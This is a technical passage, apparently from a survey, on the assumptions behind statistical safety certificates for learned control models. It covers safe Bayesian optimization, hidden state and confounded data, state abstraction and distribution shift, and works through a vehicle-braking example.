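The authors generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. A run counted as a violation if the algorithm tried any unsafe setting. The versions that computed β from a norm bound used δ = 0.01.

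| Choice | Violations, average | Violations, worst function | Runs that never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was below the permitted 1%, so a developer who tested the algorithm on many functions and looked only at the average would see nothing wrong. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each fixed function, and on the worst one 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. The functions were synthetic, so the percentages don't carry over to real machines, but they show that a wrong bound can cause frequent violations even when the kernel and the noise level are right.

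### Alternatives to the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose a different premise: a known limit L on how steeply the function can change, called a Lipschitz constant, and a known limit E on the measurement error. Their algorithm, LoSBO, uses only these two numbers to decide what is safe. If a setting gave the measurement y, then another setting at distance d is safe as long as

y − E − L·d ≥ h,

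where h is the safety threshold. Suppose the vehicle stopped 3 metres before the crossing, the measurement is accurate to 0.5 metres, and the stopping point moves by at most 2 metres per unit of brake setting. Any setting within 1.25 units then still stops the vehicle in time. This conclusion contains no δ, and it is certain if L and E are right.

In the same experiments, LoSBO had no violations, and only 0.018% of its runs never started. It also found better settings on average than SafeOpt with the true norm. However, the experiments used an L calculated from the test functions themselves, plus a 10% margin, and nobody can calculate L this way for an unknown function. The paper also points out that estimating L from data does not solve the problem, because collecting the data already requires safe settings.

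The argument for LoSBO is that engineers can understand and debate its premise. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physics or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. A limit in metres per unit of brake setting is easier to judge than a norm of 10.

A limit on steepness estimated from well-behaved settings can still be badly wrong near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number *a* at every step. If the system starts at a distance of 1, then after 100,000 steps it is about 0.00005 from the target if *a* is 0.9999, and about 22,000 away if *a* is 1.0001.

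Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm. Their algorithm simulates 1,000 random functions consistent with the measurements and derives B from the largest norms among them. The estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions, or 1%, well within the 10% that their settings allowed. The new premise is that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the simulated ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior. The test was a weak check of that premise, because the test functions were random combinations of the kernel, much like the simulated ones.

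Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, drop the norm. They treat the unknown function as one more random draw from a distribution that the analyst can simulate, and build the tube to enclose the simulated draws. This allows for functions with sudden jumps if the distribution includes them. They used the method to tune the controller of a real pendulum without a safety violation. They note that the guarantee depends on the chosen distribution. Unlike in the original guarantee, the probability averages over possible functions and does not hold for each fixed function.

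Wenzel and colleagues keep the fixed function and estimate its norm by measuring the function on finer and finer grids and extrapolating where the computed norm will level off. In the tests where they knew the true norm, their upper estimate was within 1% of it and fell below it only once, by a tiny amount. The method assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It also needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, all of them safe to take, which limits it to functions of a few variables. These conditions are realistic when an engineer wants to replace a slow control program with a fast approximation, because each measurement is then a computation, but they are not realistic for braking tests. Even with such data, Wenzel and colleagues call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic", because the theory describes ever finer grids and any real grid is finite.

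One can also drop the requirement that every trial be safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method that widens the tube when violations become too frequent, to keep their long-run rate below a chosen limit. Because the method adjusts the tube in response to violations, it suits cases where an occasional violation does little harm.

### The price of a larger class

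One could address these problems by choosing a model class so large that the true system must be in it. This makes the premise safer but widens the learned set, sometimes until the result is useless. For the vehicle at 40 km/h, dropping the formula removes the false claim but leaves an interval from 0 to 1.

Allowing every conceivable transition also loosens the worst-case bound on failure. For a model with a million possible transitions, 100,000 records of each action and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's formula gives an interval from 0 to 0.0098 for the probability of a transition to failure that never occurred in the records. If such a transition is available at every step, the worst-case probability of failure reaches about 63% after 100 steps. With the Clopper-Pearson interval, it is about 2%. Over unlimited time, the worst-case probability is 1 with either interval.

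Some kernels have spaces that contain an arbitrarily close approximation to any continuous function. Tokmak and colleagues argued in 2025 that, with such a kernel, it is a mild assumption that a continuous function belongs to the space. Fiedler and colleagues consider the assumption much more delicate, because the theorem requires the function itself to be in the space, not just a close approximation. If the function is not in the space, the norms of functions fitted to more and more of its points grow without limit, so no finite B is large enough.

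If the function does belong to the space, a developer can still choose a generous B. SafeOpt had no violations with B at twice the true norm, but 68% of its runs never started, compared with 30% at the true norm. A developer whose runs don't start will be tempted to try a smaller B, and has no reliable way to tell when B is too small.

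## Hidden state and coarse state spaces

The braking model uses the same state for every approach to the crossing, whether the road is dry or icy and whether the brakes are new or worn. This is harmless only if such differences do not affect the outcome.

Models violate this premise for two reasons. Engineers often merge detailed states into coarser ones to keep a model small, a step called state abstraction. The environment may also have a hidden state, a feature that affects what happens next but is missing from the records. In both cases the model treats different situations as one state, a problem called state aliasing.

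A larger model class does not help here. The certificate can still be wrong for the controller that will drive the vehicle, even if the list of next states, "stopped" and "skidding", is complete and the interval follows correctly from the records.

### Transition probabilities out of a merged state

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four detailed states and two actions, in which every action has a certain outcome. It merges two of the states into one, B, and leaves another as state A. The action a₀ leads to A from one of the two merged states but not from the other. An agent that picks its actions at random visits both equally often, so its records give a probability of 0.5 that a₀ leads from B to A. But if the agent has just come from A by the other action, a₁, the probability is 1. The 0.5 describes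 only how the visits to B were split between the two merged states, not any chance in the environment.

Adding the previous step to the state does not repair the model. The effect of a₀ in B depends on where the agent entered B, and the agent can repeat a₁ in B any number of times before taking a₀, so no fixed length of history is always enough to predict the result.

In general, the probability of moving from a merged state z to a merged state z′ under action a is a weighted average,

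p(z′ | z, a) = Σ w(s) · p(z′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the detailed states s inside z, and the weights w(s) add up to one. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, allow any such weights, so a single detailed MDP has a whole family of merged versions. In their five-state example, the same transition has probability 1 or 0 depending on the action before it.

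In recorded data, w(s) is the share of visits to the coarse state z that were visits to the detailed state s. That share depends on the policy that produced the data. So unless all the detailed states inside z behave alike, z has no single true transition probability for an interval to contain.

Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that samples collected through merged states can depend on one another, so the usual inequalities for independent samples do not apply. They instead use a martingale inequality, which allows for this kind of dependence, to prove that the observed frequencies come close to an average of the detailed states' transition probabilities, weighted by how often each state was actually visited. The interval's confidence level then applies to that average, which may be of little use for a policy that visits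 the detailed states in other proportions.

When a neural network learns a world model from camera images, it compresses each image into an internal state, and nobody decides explicitly which situations to merge. Allen and colleagues point out that such a state is not guaranteed to have the Markov property. They propose a training method that approximately preserves it, but their theory assumes that each raw observation identifies the detailed state, so it does not cover features that no sensor detects. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) notes that a feature can be irrelevant to the reward and still matter for safety, so a network trained to predict rewards may discard it. The studies it reviews measured task results and simulated safety costs, but these measurements do not show which parts of an internal state encode a physical hazard.

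### Ice that the drivers see and the records omit

Suppose there is ice on 10% of approaches to the crossing, and no sensor records it. A vehicle that brakes hard skids with probability 0.005 on a dry road and 0.46 on ice. The records come from human drivers, who can see the ice. They brake hard on every dry approach but on only a tenth of the icy ones. On the other icy approaches, they slow down early and brake gently.

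Of 1,000 approaches, 900 are dry and 100 are icy. The drivers brake hard 900 times on a dry road and 10 times on ice, with an average of 4.5 skids on the dry road and 4.6 on ice. The overall rate is 9.1 skids in 910 hard brakings, or 0.01. The engineers use data from 100,000 such brakings to obtain an interval of 0.0049 to 0.0151 for this rate, and conclude that the vehicle meets the limit of 0.02.

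An automatic controller now takes over. It cannot see ice, and it brakes hard on every approach. It skids with probability

0.9 · 0.005 + 0.1 · 0.46 = 0.0505,

which is more than three times the upper end of the interval. The road, the vehicle and the frequency of ice are the same as before. If ice comes and goes independently between approaches, the chance of at least one skid in ten approaches is about 40%, while the certificate puts it at 14% or less.

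The interval is correct for hard braking by these drivers. More records would only narrow it around the wrong number for the controller. Statisticians call such data confounded, because a hidden factor influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. How far the data mislead depends on the drivers' habits:

| Icy approaches on which drivers brake hard | Skid rate in the records | Upper end of the interval | Below 0.02? |
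|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.0101 | yes |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.0151 | yes |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.0341 | no |
| All | 0.0505 | 0.0556 | no |

All four rows describe the same road and lead to the same controller, whose skid probability is 0.0505. The controller passes if the drivers were careful and fails if they were reckless.

The last row gives the right answer because the drivers ignored the ice when deciding how to brake. Any other braking rule that doesn't depend on the ice would also give the right answer, such as braking hard on a randomly chosen half of all approaches. The drawback is that someone has to brake hard on ice to collect the data.

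Confounding is common wherever experts produced the records. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, describe doctors who choose treatments partly by symptoms or early warning signs that never enter the medical record. A model learned from those records treats outcomes that are partly due to the doctors' judgement as effects of the treatment.

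### Offline and online statistics

Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, give formulas for both skid rates. Let x be the visible state, u the action, w the hidden variable and x′ the next visible state, and let π(u | x, w) be the probability that whoever produced the data takes action u. The records then follow the offline statistics

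P_offline(x′ | x, u) = Σ P(w | x) π(u | x, w) P(x′ | x, u, w) / Σ P(w | x) π(u | x, w),

where both sums run over the values of w. A controller that cannot see w meets the online statistics

P_online(x′ | x, u) = Σ P(w | x) P(x′ | x, u, w).

For the vehicle, the offline formula gives 0.0091/0.91 = 0.01 and the online formula gives 0.0505. The results differ because of the factor π. If π is the same for every w, it cancels and the two formulas agree.

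Jing and Nakahira's own worked example is more extreme. The hidden variable has two equally likely values. A certain action is always safe under the first value but safe with probability only 0.1 under the second, and the operator who produced the data never takes it in the second case. The data therefore contain only successes, so the offline probability of safety is 1, while the online probability is 0.55. Collecting more data from this operator would not reveal any failures.

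They also simulated a car on a road with hidden slipperiness, which weakens acceleration and braking. The car had to obey a speed limit that varied along the road. The drivers in the data could see how slippery the road was and braked harder when it was worse. The objective was to stay safe over ten steps with a probability of at least 0.8.

One of the two controllers Jing and Nakahira compared used a discrete-time control barrier function, an existing type of safety certificate that permits an action only if the expected safety margin after it is high enough relative to the present margin. Its settings guarantee the objective if the transition probabilities are right. They gave the controller the offline statistics and ran 100 simulations of 100 trajectories each. The controller missed the objective, even though its actions satisfied the certificate's condition.

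Their own controller met the objective. It permits an action only if the long-run probability of safety after that action is at least the average over a reference policy's actions. Such an action always exists, since the best action cannot be worse than the average. But the simulation gave the controller the correct long-run probabilities, which in practice someone would have to estimate from the confounded data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that offline statistics can invalidate a certificate than that a controller can correct for this in practice.

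### Recovering the online probability

For the estimation, Jing and Nakahira point to methods from causal inference and work out one that uses a mediator, an observed variable through which the action has its whole effect. On the vehicle, this could be the brake pressure. Suppose a driver who brakes hard always produces high pressure, and that a rare fault, unrelated to ice, sometimes produces high pressure when the driver has chosen to brake gently. The drivers brake gently only on ice, so the skid rate in these faulty cases is 0.46. Drivers choose hard braking on 91% of approaches and gentle braking on 9%. Weighting the skid rates at high pressure by these shares gives

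0.91 · 0.01 + 0.09 · 0.46 = 0.0505,

which is the controller's skid probability, obtained without any record of ice. The calculation is valid only if the driver's choice affects skidding through the pressure alone and ice affects the pressure only through the driver's choice. It also needs enough faults to estimate the 0.46. Engineers may know from the design of the brakes that the causal conditions hold, but they cannot read this off the skid records.

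Venkatesh and Malikopoulos instead use proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one, and they require certain probability matrices to be invertible. Their method corrects expected rewards but not the transition model, which is still an average over the recorded behaviour. For the vehicle, that average would be 0.01, so a failure probability computed from the transitions alone would be as wrong as before.

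The engineers can bound the controller's skid probability without knowing about ice or brake pressure if they also have records of the approaches on which drivers did not brake hard. Sampling error aside, drivers braked hard and skidded on 0.91% of all approaches. On another 9% they did not brake hard, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had. The controller's skid probability is 0.0091 if none of those vehicles would have skidded and 0.0991 if all of them would have. The true value, 0.0505, lies in between. This range is too wide to verify a limit of 0.02, and more records from the same drivers would not narrow it, because its width is the share of approaches without hard braking.

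### A hidden difference between vehicles

Jing and Nakahira's method has its own independence assumption. Given the present visible state, the hidden variable must be independent of all earlier states, actions and hidden values. The environment then draws the hidden variable afresh at every step, so the visible state keeps the Markov property and confounding is the only remaining problem. In their simulation, the slipperiness at each step depends only on the car's position. Ice that stays on the road all morning or any lasting property of the vehicle would violate the assumption.

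A lasting hidden difference causes problems even when the data are not confounded. Suppose a tenth of all vehicles have an undetected brake fault and skid with probability 0.1 each time they brake hard. The other vehicles never skid. The engineers record one hard braking from each of 100,000 randomly chosen vehicles. These are independent trials with a skid probability of 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, so the interval from 0.0049 to 0.0151 is valid in the ordinary sense.

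Now suppose the barrier at the crossing withstands one skid but not two in a row by the same vehicle. In a Markov chain with a skid probability of 0.01, two in a row have probability 0.01², or 0.0001. In reality, the vehicle must be faulty and then skid twice, which has probability 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.001. Robust verification does not catch the error, because the worst case in the interval is 0.0151², or about 0.00023, which is still below 0.001. Allowing the skid probability to change between steps does not raise this worst case, since the highest value is 0.0151 at both steps.

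| Event | True probability | Chain with p = 0.01 | Worst case in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skid on one approach | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0151 |
| Two skids in a row | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00023 |
| Three skids in a row | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000034 |
| At least one skid in ten approaches | 0.065 | 0.096 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the model overestimates the risk because the skids are concentrated in a few vehicles. The same model greatly underestimates the risk of violating another safety property.

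The engineers could add to the state whether the vehicle has skidded before. A vehicle that has skidded is certainly faulty, so its next skid has probability 0.1, and the extended model gives the correct probability of two skids in a row. It is still not exact, because the probability that a vehicle is faulty also depends on how many approaches it has made without a skid. That probability falls from 10% to about 3.7% after ten such approaches, and the number of approaches has no upper limit. The engineers would also need different data, since records of single brakings contain no consecutive steps from which to estimate the new probabilities or test the Markov property.

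Another option is to assume a limit on how much the hidden factor can matter. Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* for a factor that stays fixed over a whole trajectory. They assume that knowing the hidden factor multiplies or divides the odds of any transition, p/(1−p) for a probability p, by at most Δ. With Δ = 1 the factor has no influence, and as Δ grows the bounds on the transition's probability approach 0 and 1. The odds of a skid are 0.0101 in the records and 0.111 for a faulty vehicle, so Δ has to be at least 11 to cover the faulty vehicles. An expert who chose Δ = 5 would rule out any skid probability above 0.048.

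The data do not determine Δ. Lally and colleagues calibrate it by hiding each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds change. This gives a valid limit if no hidden variable matters more than the strongest recorded one. They tested the approach in a simulator of sepsis treatment where the hidden factor was diabetes, which 20% of the simulated patients have. Ignoring diabetes made the estimated results of treatment too optimistic, especially for diabetic patients. The calibrated Δ brought the estimates for diabetic patients close to those computed with the true influence of diabetes, but made the estimates for other patients too pessimistic.

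### Sound ways to merge states

An abstraction is sound if a bound computed on the merged model also holds for the detailed system. Averaging the behaviour of the merged states does not ensure this. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a merged state usually has to be nondeterministic, because it groups states with similar but distinct behaviour. The model allows any of these behaviours, and the verification computes a bound for the worst case.

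Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, compare averaging with two nondeterministic methods of merging detailed states. In their example, an action leads to a certain next state with probability 0.1 from one detailed state and 0 from another. Averaging gives the merged state a probability of 0.05, while an interval MDP gives it a range from 0 to 0.1. In a stochastic game, an opponent picks one of the detailed states, and the system then moves according to that state's own probabilities. The averaged model's value can be too high or too low, but they prove that the interval MDP and the game both yield a range that contains the true value for every detailed state.

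If the engineers know the skid probabilities for both road conditions, the merged braking state gets an interval from 0.005 to 0.46. The upper end is a valid bound however often there is ice and whatever the drivers did, but it is nine times the controller's actual skid probability. In the example with faulty vehicles, the interval runs from 0 to 0.1. The worst case for two skids in a row is then 0.01, which is ten times the true value, because it is calculated as if every vehicle were faulty.

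The game can give a tighter bound than the interval MDP because the opponent has to pick a detailed state that exists, while the intervals also allow combinations of probabilities that no detailed state has. But a policy found by solving the game may be impossible to follow, because the system chooses its action after the opponent has picked the detailed state. For example, the policy may brake differently on ice and on a dry road, which a controller cannot do if it has no way to detect ice.

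Schmidt and colleagues need the complete detailed MDP, because they take the lowest and highest probability over all the states they merge. Their running example, an electric taxi on a grid, has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. Bacci and Parker need the policy's neural network and an exact model of how the environment responds to each action. For each merged state, they compute the lowest and highest probability with which the network selects each action, and they prove that the worst case over these intervals bounds the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. Simple versions of this method gave bounds too high to be useful, so they split the merged states until the intervals were narrow enough. Bacci and Parker do not cover partial observability.

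An analyst who doesn't know the detailed probabilities can instead widen each learned interval by a proven bound on the abstraction error. Starre and colleagues assume a number η such that, for any two detailed states in the same merged state, the probabilities of moving to any given merged state differ by at most η. Any weighted average of these probabilities then also differs from each of them by at most η. In the ice example, η is 0.455, so the upper end of the interval rises from 0.0151 to 0.4701, which covers the 0.46. Proving such a bound still takes knowledge of the detailed system, because records that omit ice contain no information about its effect.

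Small values of η can add up. Starre and colleagues quote a bound from earlier work on how much total reward a system can lose by planning in the merged model:

(2η + 2γ(n−1)η) / (1−γ)².

Here n is the number of merged states and γ is the discount factor, so a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its value. With n = 100, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.001, the bound is about 18. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 10, so this bound is uninformative. With η = 0.0001, the bound is 1.8.

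When the merged states are regions of a continuous space, the abstraction error can be bounded using a Lipschitz constant for the system's dynamics. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds a sound interval MDP from records in this way. Suppose a model merges all approach speeds from 19 to 21 km/h. In one record, a vehicle at 19.5 km/h stopped 2 metres before the crossing, and the engineers know that the stopping point shifts by at most 1.5 metres per km/h. Under the same random disturbances, a vehicle at 21 km/h could have stopped up to 2.25 metres further on, 0.25 metres past the line, so the record counts as a possible overrun. If the engineers split the region at 20 km/h, the shift is at most 0.75 metres, and the record counts as a certain stop.

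Nazeri and colleagues treat every record this way. They use the Clopper-Pearson method to compute an interval for the probability of each next state. The lower end comes from the number of records that certainly lead to that state, and the upper end from the number that possibly do. In a simulated car-parking task with 200 million records and 144 merged states, the whole model was correct with 95% confidence. The bounds were uninformative when the calculation treated each region as a single piece, but useful when it divided each region into nine cells.

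This method turns records into a sound abstraction, provided that the records contain the full continuous state, the Lipschitz constant is valid, and the disturbances are independent from one step to the next and always follow the same distribution. If no sensor records ice, the engineers have to count it among the disturbances. Ice that persists between steps breaks the independence condition. If drivers avoided braking hard on ice, the disturbances in the hard-braking records also do not follow the distribution that the controller will meet.

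## Changing dynamics and deployment in a different environment

The theorem behind the vehicle's certificate refers to "the true transition probabilities", which assumes there is only one set of them. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise proves that the transition probabilities of "the true MDP" lie within the learned intervals with a stated confidence. Such results need two premises, either of which can fail while the other holds. The first is stationarity, which means that the probabilities stayed the same while the engineers collected the data. The second is that the same probabilities hold when the system is in use, and researchers call a violation of this premise distribution shift.

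### Where each premise enters the proof

Hoeffding's inequality does not require stationarity. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) states it for independent, bounded observations whose expected values may all differ. A corollary adds the condition that every observation has the same expected value μ, which turns the result into an interval for μ. If the skid probability changed during data collection, the engineers still have a valid 99% interval, but for the average of the probabilities at the recorded brakings. The proof uses stationarity only to equate this average with a single skid probability p.

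Suppose the site repaves the crossing after 80,000 of the 100,000 recorded brakings, and the new surface is more slippery. The skid probability rises from 0.004 to 0.034. The average over all the brakings is

0.8 · 0.004 + 0.2 · 0.034 = 0.01,

so the records show about 1,000 skids, as before, and give the familiar interval from 0.0049 to 0.0151. It contains the average but neither of the two probabilities that the vehicle actually had. On the new surface, the vehicle skids more than twice as often as the upper end allows.

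The premise about deployment is needed later, when the learned set is used to certify the vehicle. The worst case over the set bounds the vehicle's failure probability only if the set contains the actual probabilities during deployment. Suppose the skid probability was 0.01 throughout data collection, but the site repaves the crossing on the day the controller takes over. The interval is then correct for the data collection period, but the certificate is as wrong as in the first case.

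*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) points out that even if an analyst learns a robust MDP from data, nothing guarantees that the data represent reality, especially if they come from a simulator. A simulator can be perfectly stationary, because its program never changes, and still differ from the deployment environment.

The following cases all lead to the same interval:

| Skid probability during recording | Skid probability in use | In the interval? | Does the bound of 0.0151 hold? |
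|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | no | no |
| 0.004, then 0.034 | 0.034 | no | no |
| 0.004, then 0.034 | 0.004 | no | yes, by luck |
| 0.004 in summer, 0.034 in winter | the same seasons | no | only on average over the year |

In the last row, a fifth of all brakings happen in winter, both in the records and in use. The model correctly predicts the yearly total of skids. But over ten winter approaches, the chance of at least one skid is about 29%, above the certified bound of 14%. One could also treat the season as an unrecorded variable, like the ice that no sensor detected.

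In a model with several states, the average can describe an environment unlike any that produced the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) gives an example with two states and two actions in each. At any time, one action is certain to move the system to the other state and one does nothing, but the actions swap roles three times, at regular intervals. Under its policies, the system almost always picks the action that currently does nothing.

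After 1,000 steps, the system has used one of the actions 251 times in state 1 and reached state 2 once. Hoeffding's interval for this transition, with δ = 0.01, runs from 0 to about 0.11, although the true probability was always either 0 or 1. If state 2 were a failure state, the model would give a low failure probability to an action that leads straight to failure half the time. Cheung and colleagues built the example to show how a learning algorithm can go wrong, and few real policies would time their actions so badly. But a milder form of the same error occurs whenever the system used an action mostly while that action had one particular effect.

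### Intervals that widen when new data conflict with old

One remedy is to let new data override old data. In their work on anytime learning, Suilen and colleagues point out that Hoeffding intervals do not allow this, because the form of the inequality they use assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. They left these intervals out of their experiment on changing environments because such guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes. That is slightly too strong, since Seldin's version of the inequality still gives a valid statement about the average, but this is of little use to someone who wants to know how the vehicle behaves today.

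Their alternative treats an old interval as if it were worth a certain number n of past observations, and keeps a low and a high value for n. After N new brakings with k skids, each end of the interval moves to

(n · old end + k) / (n + N).

If the new skid rate k/N lies inside the old interval, both ends use the high value of n and move only a little. If it lies outside, the end nearer the new rate uses the low value and moves further than the other end, so the interval can widen.

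Suppose the old interval runs from 0.005 to 0.015 and carries the weight of between 500 and 5,000 observations. The first 1,000 brakings on the new surface include 34 skids. The upper end moves to (500 · 0.015 + 34) / 1,500, or about 0.028, and the lower end to (5,000 · 0.005 + 34) / 6,000, or about 0.010, which makes the interval almost twice as wide.

Normally each update also adds N to both values of n, so after a long history, new data changes the interval very little. If the old interval counted as 100,000 observations, the same 34 skids would raise its upper end only from 0.015 to 0.0152. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap n for changing environments.

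The method's intervals do not come with a confidence level. In the example, the new interval from 0.010 to 0.028 still misses the true probability of 0.034, and a second batch like the first would raise the upper end only to 0.032. Without the cap, the intervals converge to the true probabilities as long as the environment does not change. But Suilen and colleagues do not prove a limit on how often an interval misses the true probability at a given time, so the intervals provide no δ for a safety result based on them.

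They tested the method on a chain of 30 states. One action moved the system forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start, a second action had these probabilities reversed, and a third gave each outcome probability 0.5. They swapped the probabilities after between 100 and 100,000 runs, so that the best action became the worst. Their method was the only one tested that found the best policy both before and after the change, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. The experiment measured how well the policies performed, but not how often the intervals contained the true probabilities.

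### One unknown model or a new choice at every step

Robust verification treats the transition probabilities as chosen by an opponent, called nature. Whether this covers change over time depends on how one reads the uncertainty set, as Suilen and colleagues explain in their survey of robust MDPs. Under the static reading, nature picks a probability for each transition once and keeps it for the whole run, while under the dynamic reading it can choose again at every step.

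The static and dynamic readings can give different answers. Suppose the skid probability p lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the harmful event is a normal stop followed by a skid. Under the static reading, p is the same on both approaches, so the event has probability (1−p) · p, which is at most 0.25. Under the dynamic reading, p can be 0.1 on the first approach and 0.9 on the second, so the probability can reach 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81.

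The two readings agree on the most common question, whether the system ever reaches a failure state, if each state and action has its own separate intervals. The worst-case transition probabilities then depend only on the current state and action, so changing them between visits does not make the worst case any worse. Over a limited number of steps, changing them may make it worse, but the step-by-step computation of V allows for that, so its result is valid under both readings.

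An analyst can make the static reading explicit with a multi-environment MDP, a finite list of complete models, one of which applies from start to finish. A policy can then use the history of a run to infer which model applies and adjust, for example by braking earlier after the first skid. However, the best policy may have to depend on the whole history and choose some actions at random.

The dynamic reading helps during verification. If the skid probability varies between 0.005 and 0.015 with the weather, the bounds of 0.0151 for one approach and 0.14 for ten remain valid whatever the pattern. But the dynamic reading allows only probabilities within the learned set, so it does not correct a set learned from drifting data. In the repaving example, the set runs from 0.0049 to 0.0151 and does not cover a skid probability of 0.034.

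### How much a small shift can add to the risk

To cover values outside the learned set, the engineers need a limit on the change. The usual measure is total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. In the braking model, it is the change in the skid probability, which was 0.03 in the repaving example. Let η be an upper limit on the total variation for every state and action.

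If each step's distribution moves by at most η, the probability of any event over H steps moves by at most Hη. To see why, imagine one run in the old environment and one in the new, with the same policy and starting state. While the two runs are in the same state, one can link their random draws so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1−η. They then stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1−η)ᴴ, so the probability of any event differs by at most

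1 − (1−η)ᴴ ≤ Hη.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for a broader class of approximately equivalent Markov chains and note that it can be adapted to MDPs. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. This follows from a case where failure is impossible in the model but every step in the real environment leads to failure with probability η. The model gives a failure probability of 0, and the true value is exactly 1 − (1−η)ᴴ.

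| η | Steps H | Hη | 1 − (1−η)ᴴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If an engineer has verified a failure probability of 0.001 over 1,000 steps but allows for a shift of η = 0.0001 at each step, the engineer can certify only a failure probability of about 0.1. To meet a limit of 0.02 over 1,000 steps with this bound, η has to be below 0.00002 even if the failure probability in the model is zero. Such small shifts are also hard to notice. Another of Bian and Abate's results implies that when η is 0.0001, someone who sees a single 1,000-step run and has to guess which of two equally likely environments produced it will be right at most 55% of the time.

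The bound counts every difference between the two runs as a failure. Many differences do no harm, so adding η to each interval and repeating the robust verification can give a better result. For a single approach, the vehicle's computed bound is about 0.0048 below the limit of 0.02, so its certificate tolerates any η up to that size.

### Where η could come from

The original records cannot determine η if the change happens after data collection. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes a limit on the shift that is either chosen as part of the design or estimated from samples with a stated confidence.

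The estimate requires many samples from the new environment. Measuring one transition probability to within 0.0001 at δ = 0.01 takes about 265 million trials by Hoeffding's formula, or roughly 6.6 million with an interval designed for counts if the skid probability is near 0.01. Someone with that many new records can discard the old ones and relearn the model.

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward to perform well in every environment within a set distance of a reference environment. That distance is often a design choice. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) motivates the approach by noting that a policy learned in an ideal environment might fail catastrophically after small changes. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) tests policies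 in perturbed versions of a small training environment with five states and three steps. The ordinary policy's performance dropped sharply as the perturbation grew, and all the robust policies outperformed it once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. Such tests measure how a shift of a given size affects a policy, but not how large the shift at a particular site will be.

Cheung and colleagues use a variation budget B, which limits the sum of the changes at each step over the whole period. The change at a step is the largest change in any transition distribution, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation. Every distribution in the period is therefore within B/2 of the period's average in total variation. In the repaving example, B/2 is 0.03, and adding it to the interval raises the upper end from 0.0151 to 0.0451. The interval then covers the true value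 of 0.034, and the vehicle correctly fails the requirement.

Cheung and colleagues also widen their sets, but they chose the amount to limit lost reward, and it may not be enough for the sets to contain every distribution. A second algorithm in the paper works without knowing the budget B, but its guaranteed bound still grows with B, so calculating the bound's value requires knowing B.

For a physical system, the best source for a limit on how much the dynamics can change is probably engineering knowledge, such as a wear limit for tyres or a maintenance schedule for the road. But a limit on gradual wear does not cover sudden changes, such as the site repaving the crossing.

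### Measured losses of coverage

Several experiments from 2026 measured how much a shift can reduce coverage. They concern prediction sets and certificates for model updates. None involves a learned MDP, so their percentages do not carry over to the vehicle.

| What changed | Target coverage | Before the change | After the change | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, for five kidney-disease models | 90% | 80–98% | 21–25% | 61 patients before, 97 after |
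| Other agents' answers, for four language models | 90% | 90.0% | 73.9% | two question sets, three random seeds |
| Smooth drift, for update certificates | 95% | 99.98% | 93.6% | 4,290 streams before, 715 after |
| Sudden bursts, for update certificates | 95% | 99.98% | 84.1% | 4,290 streams before, 715 after |

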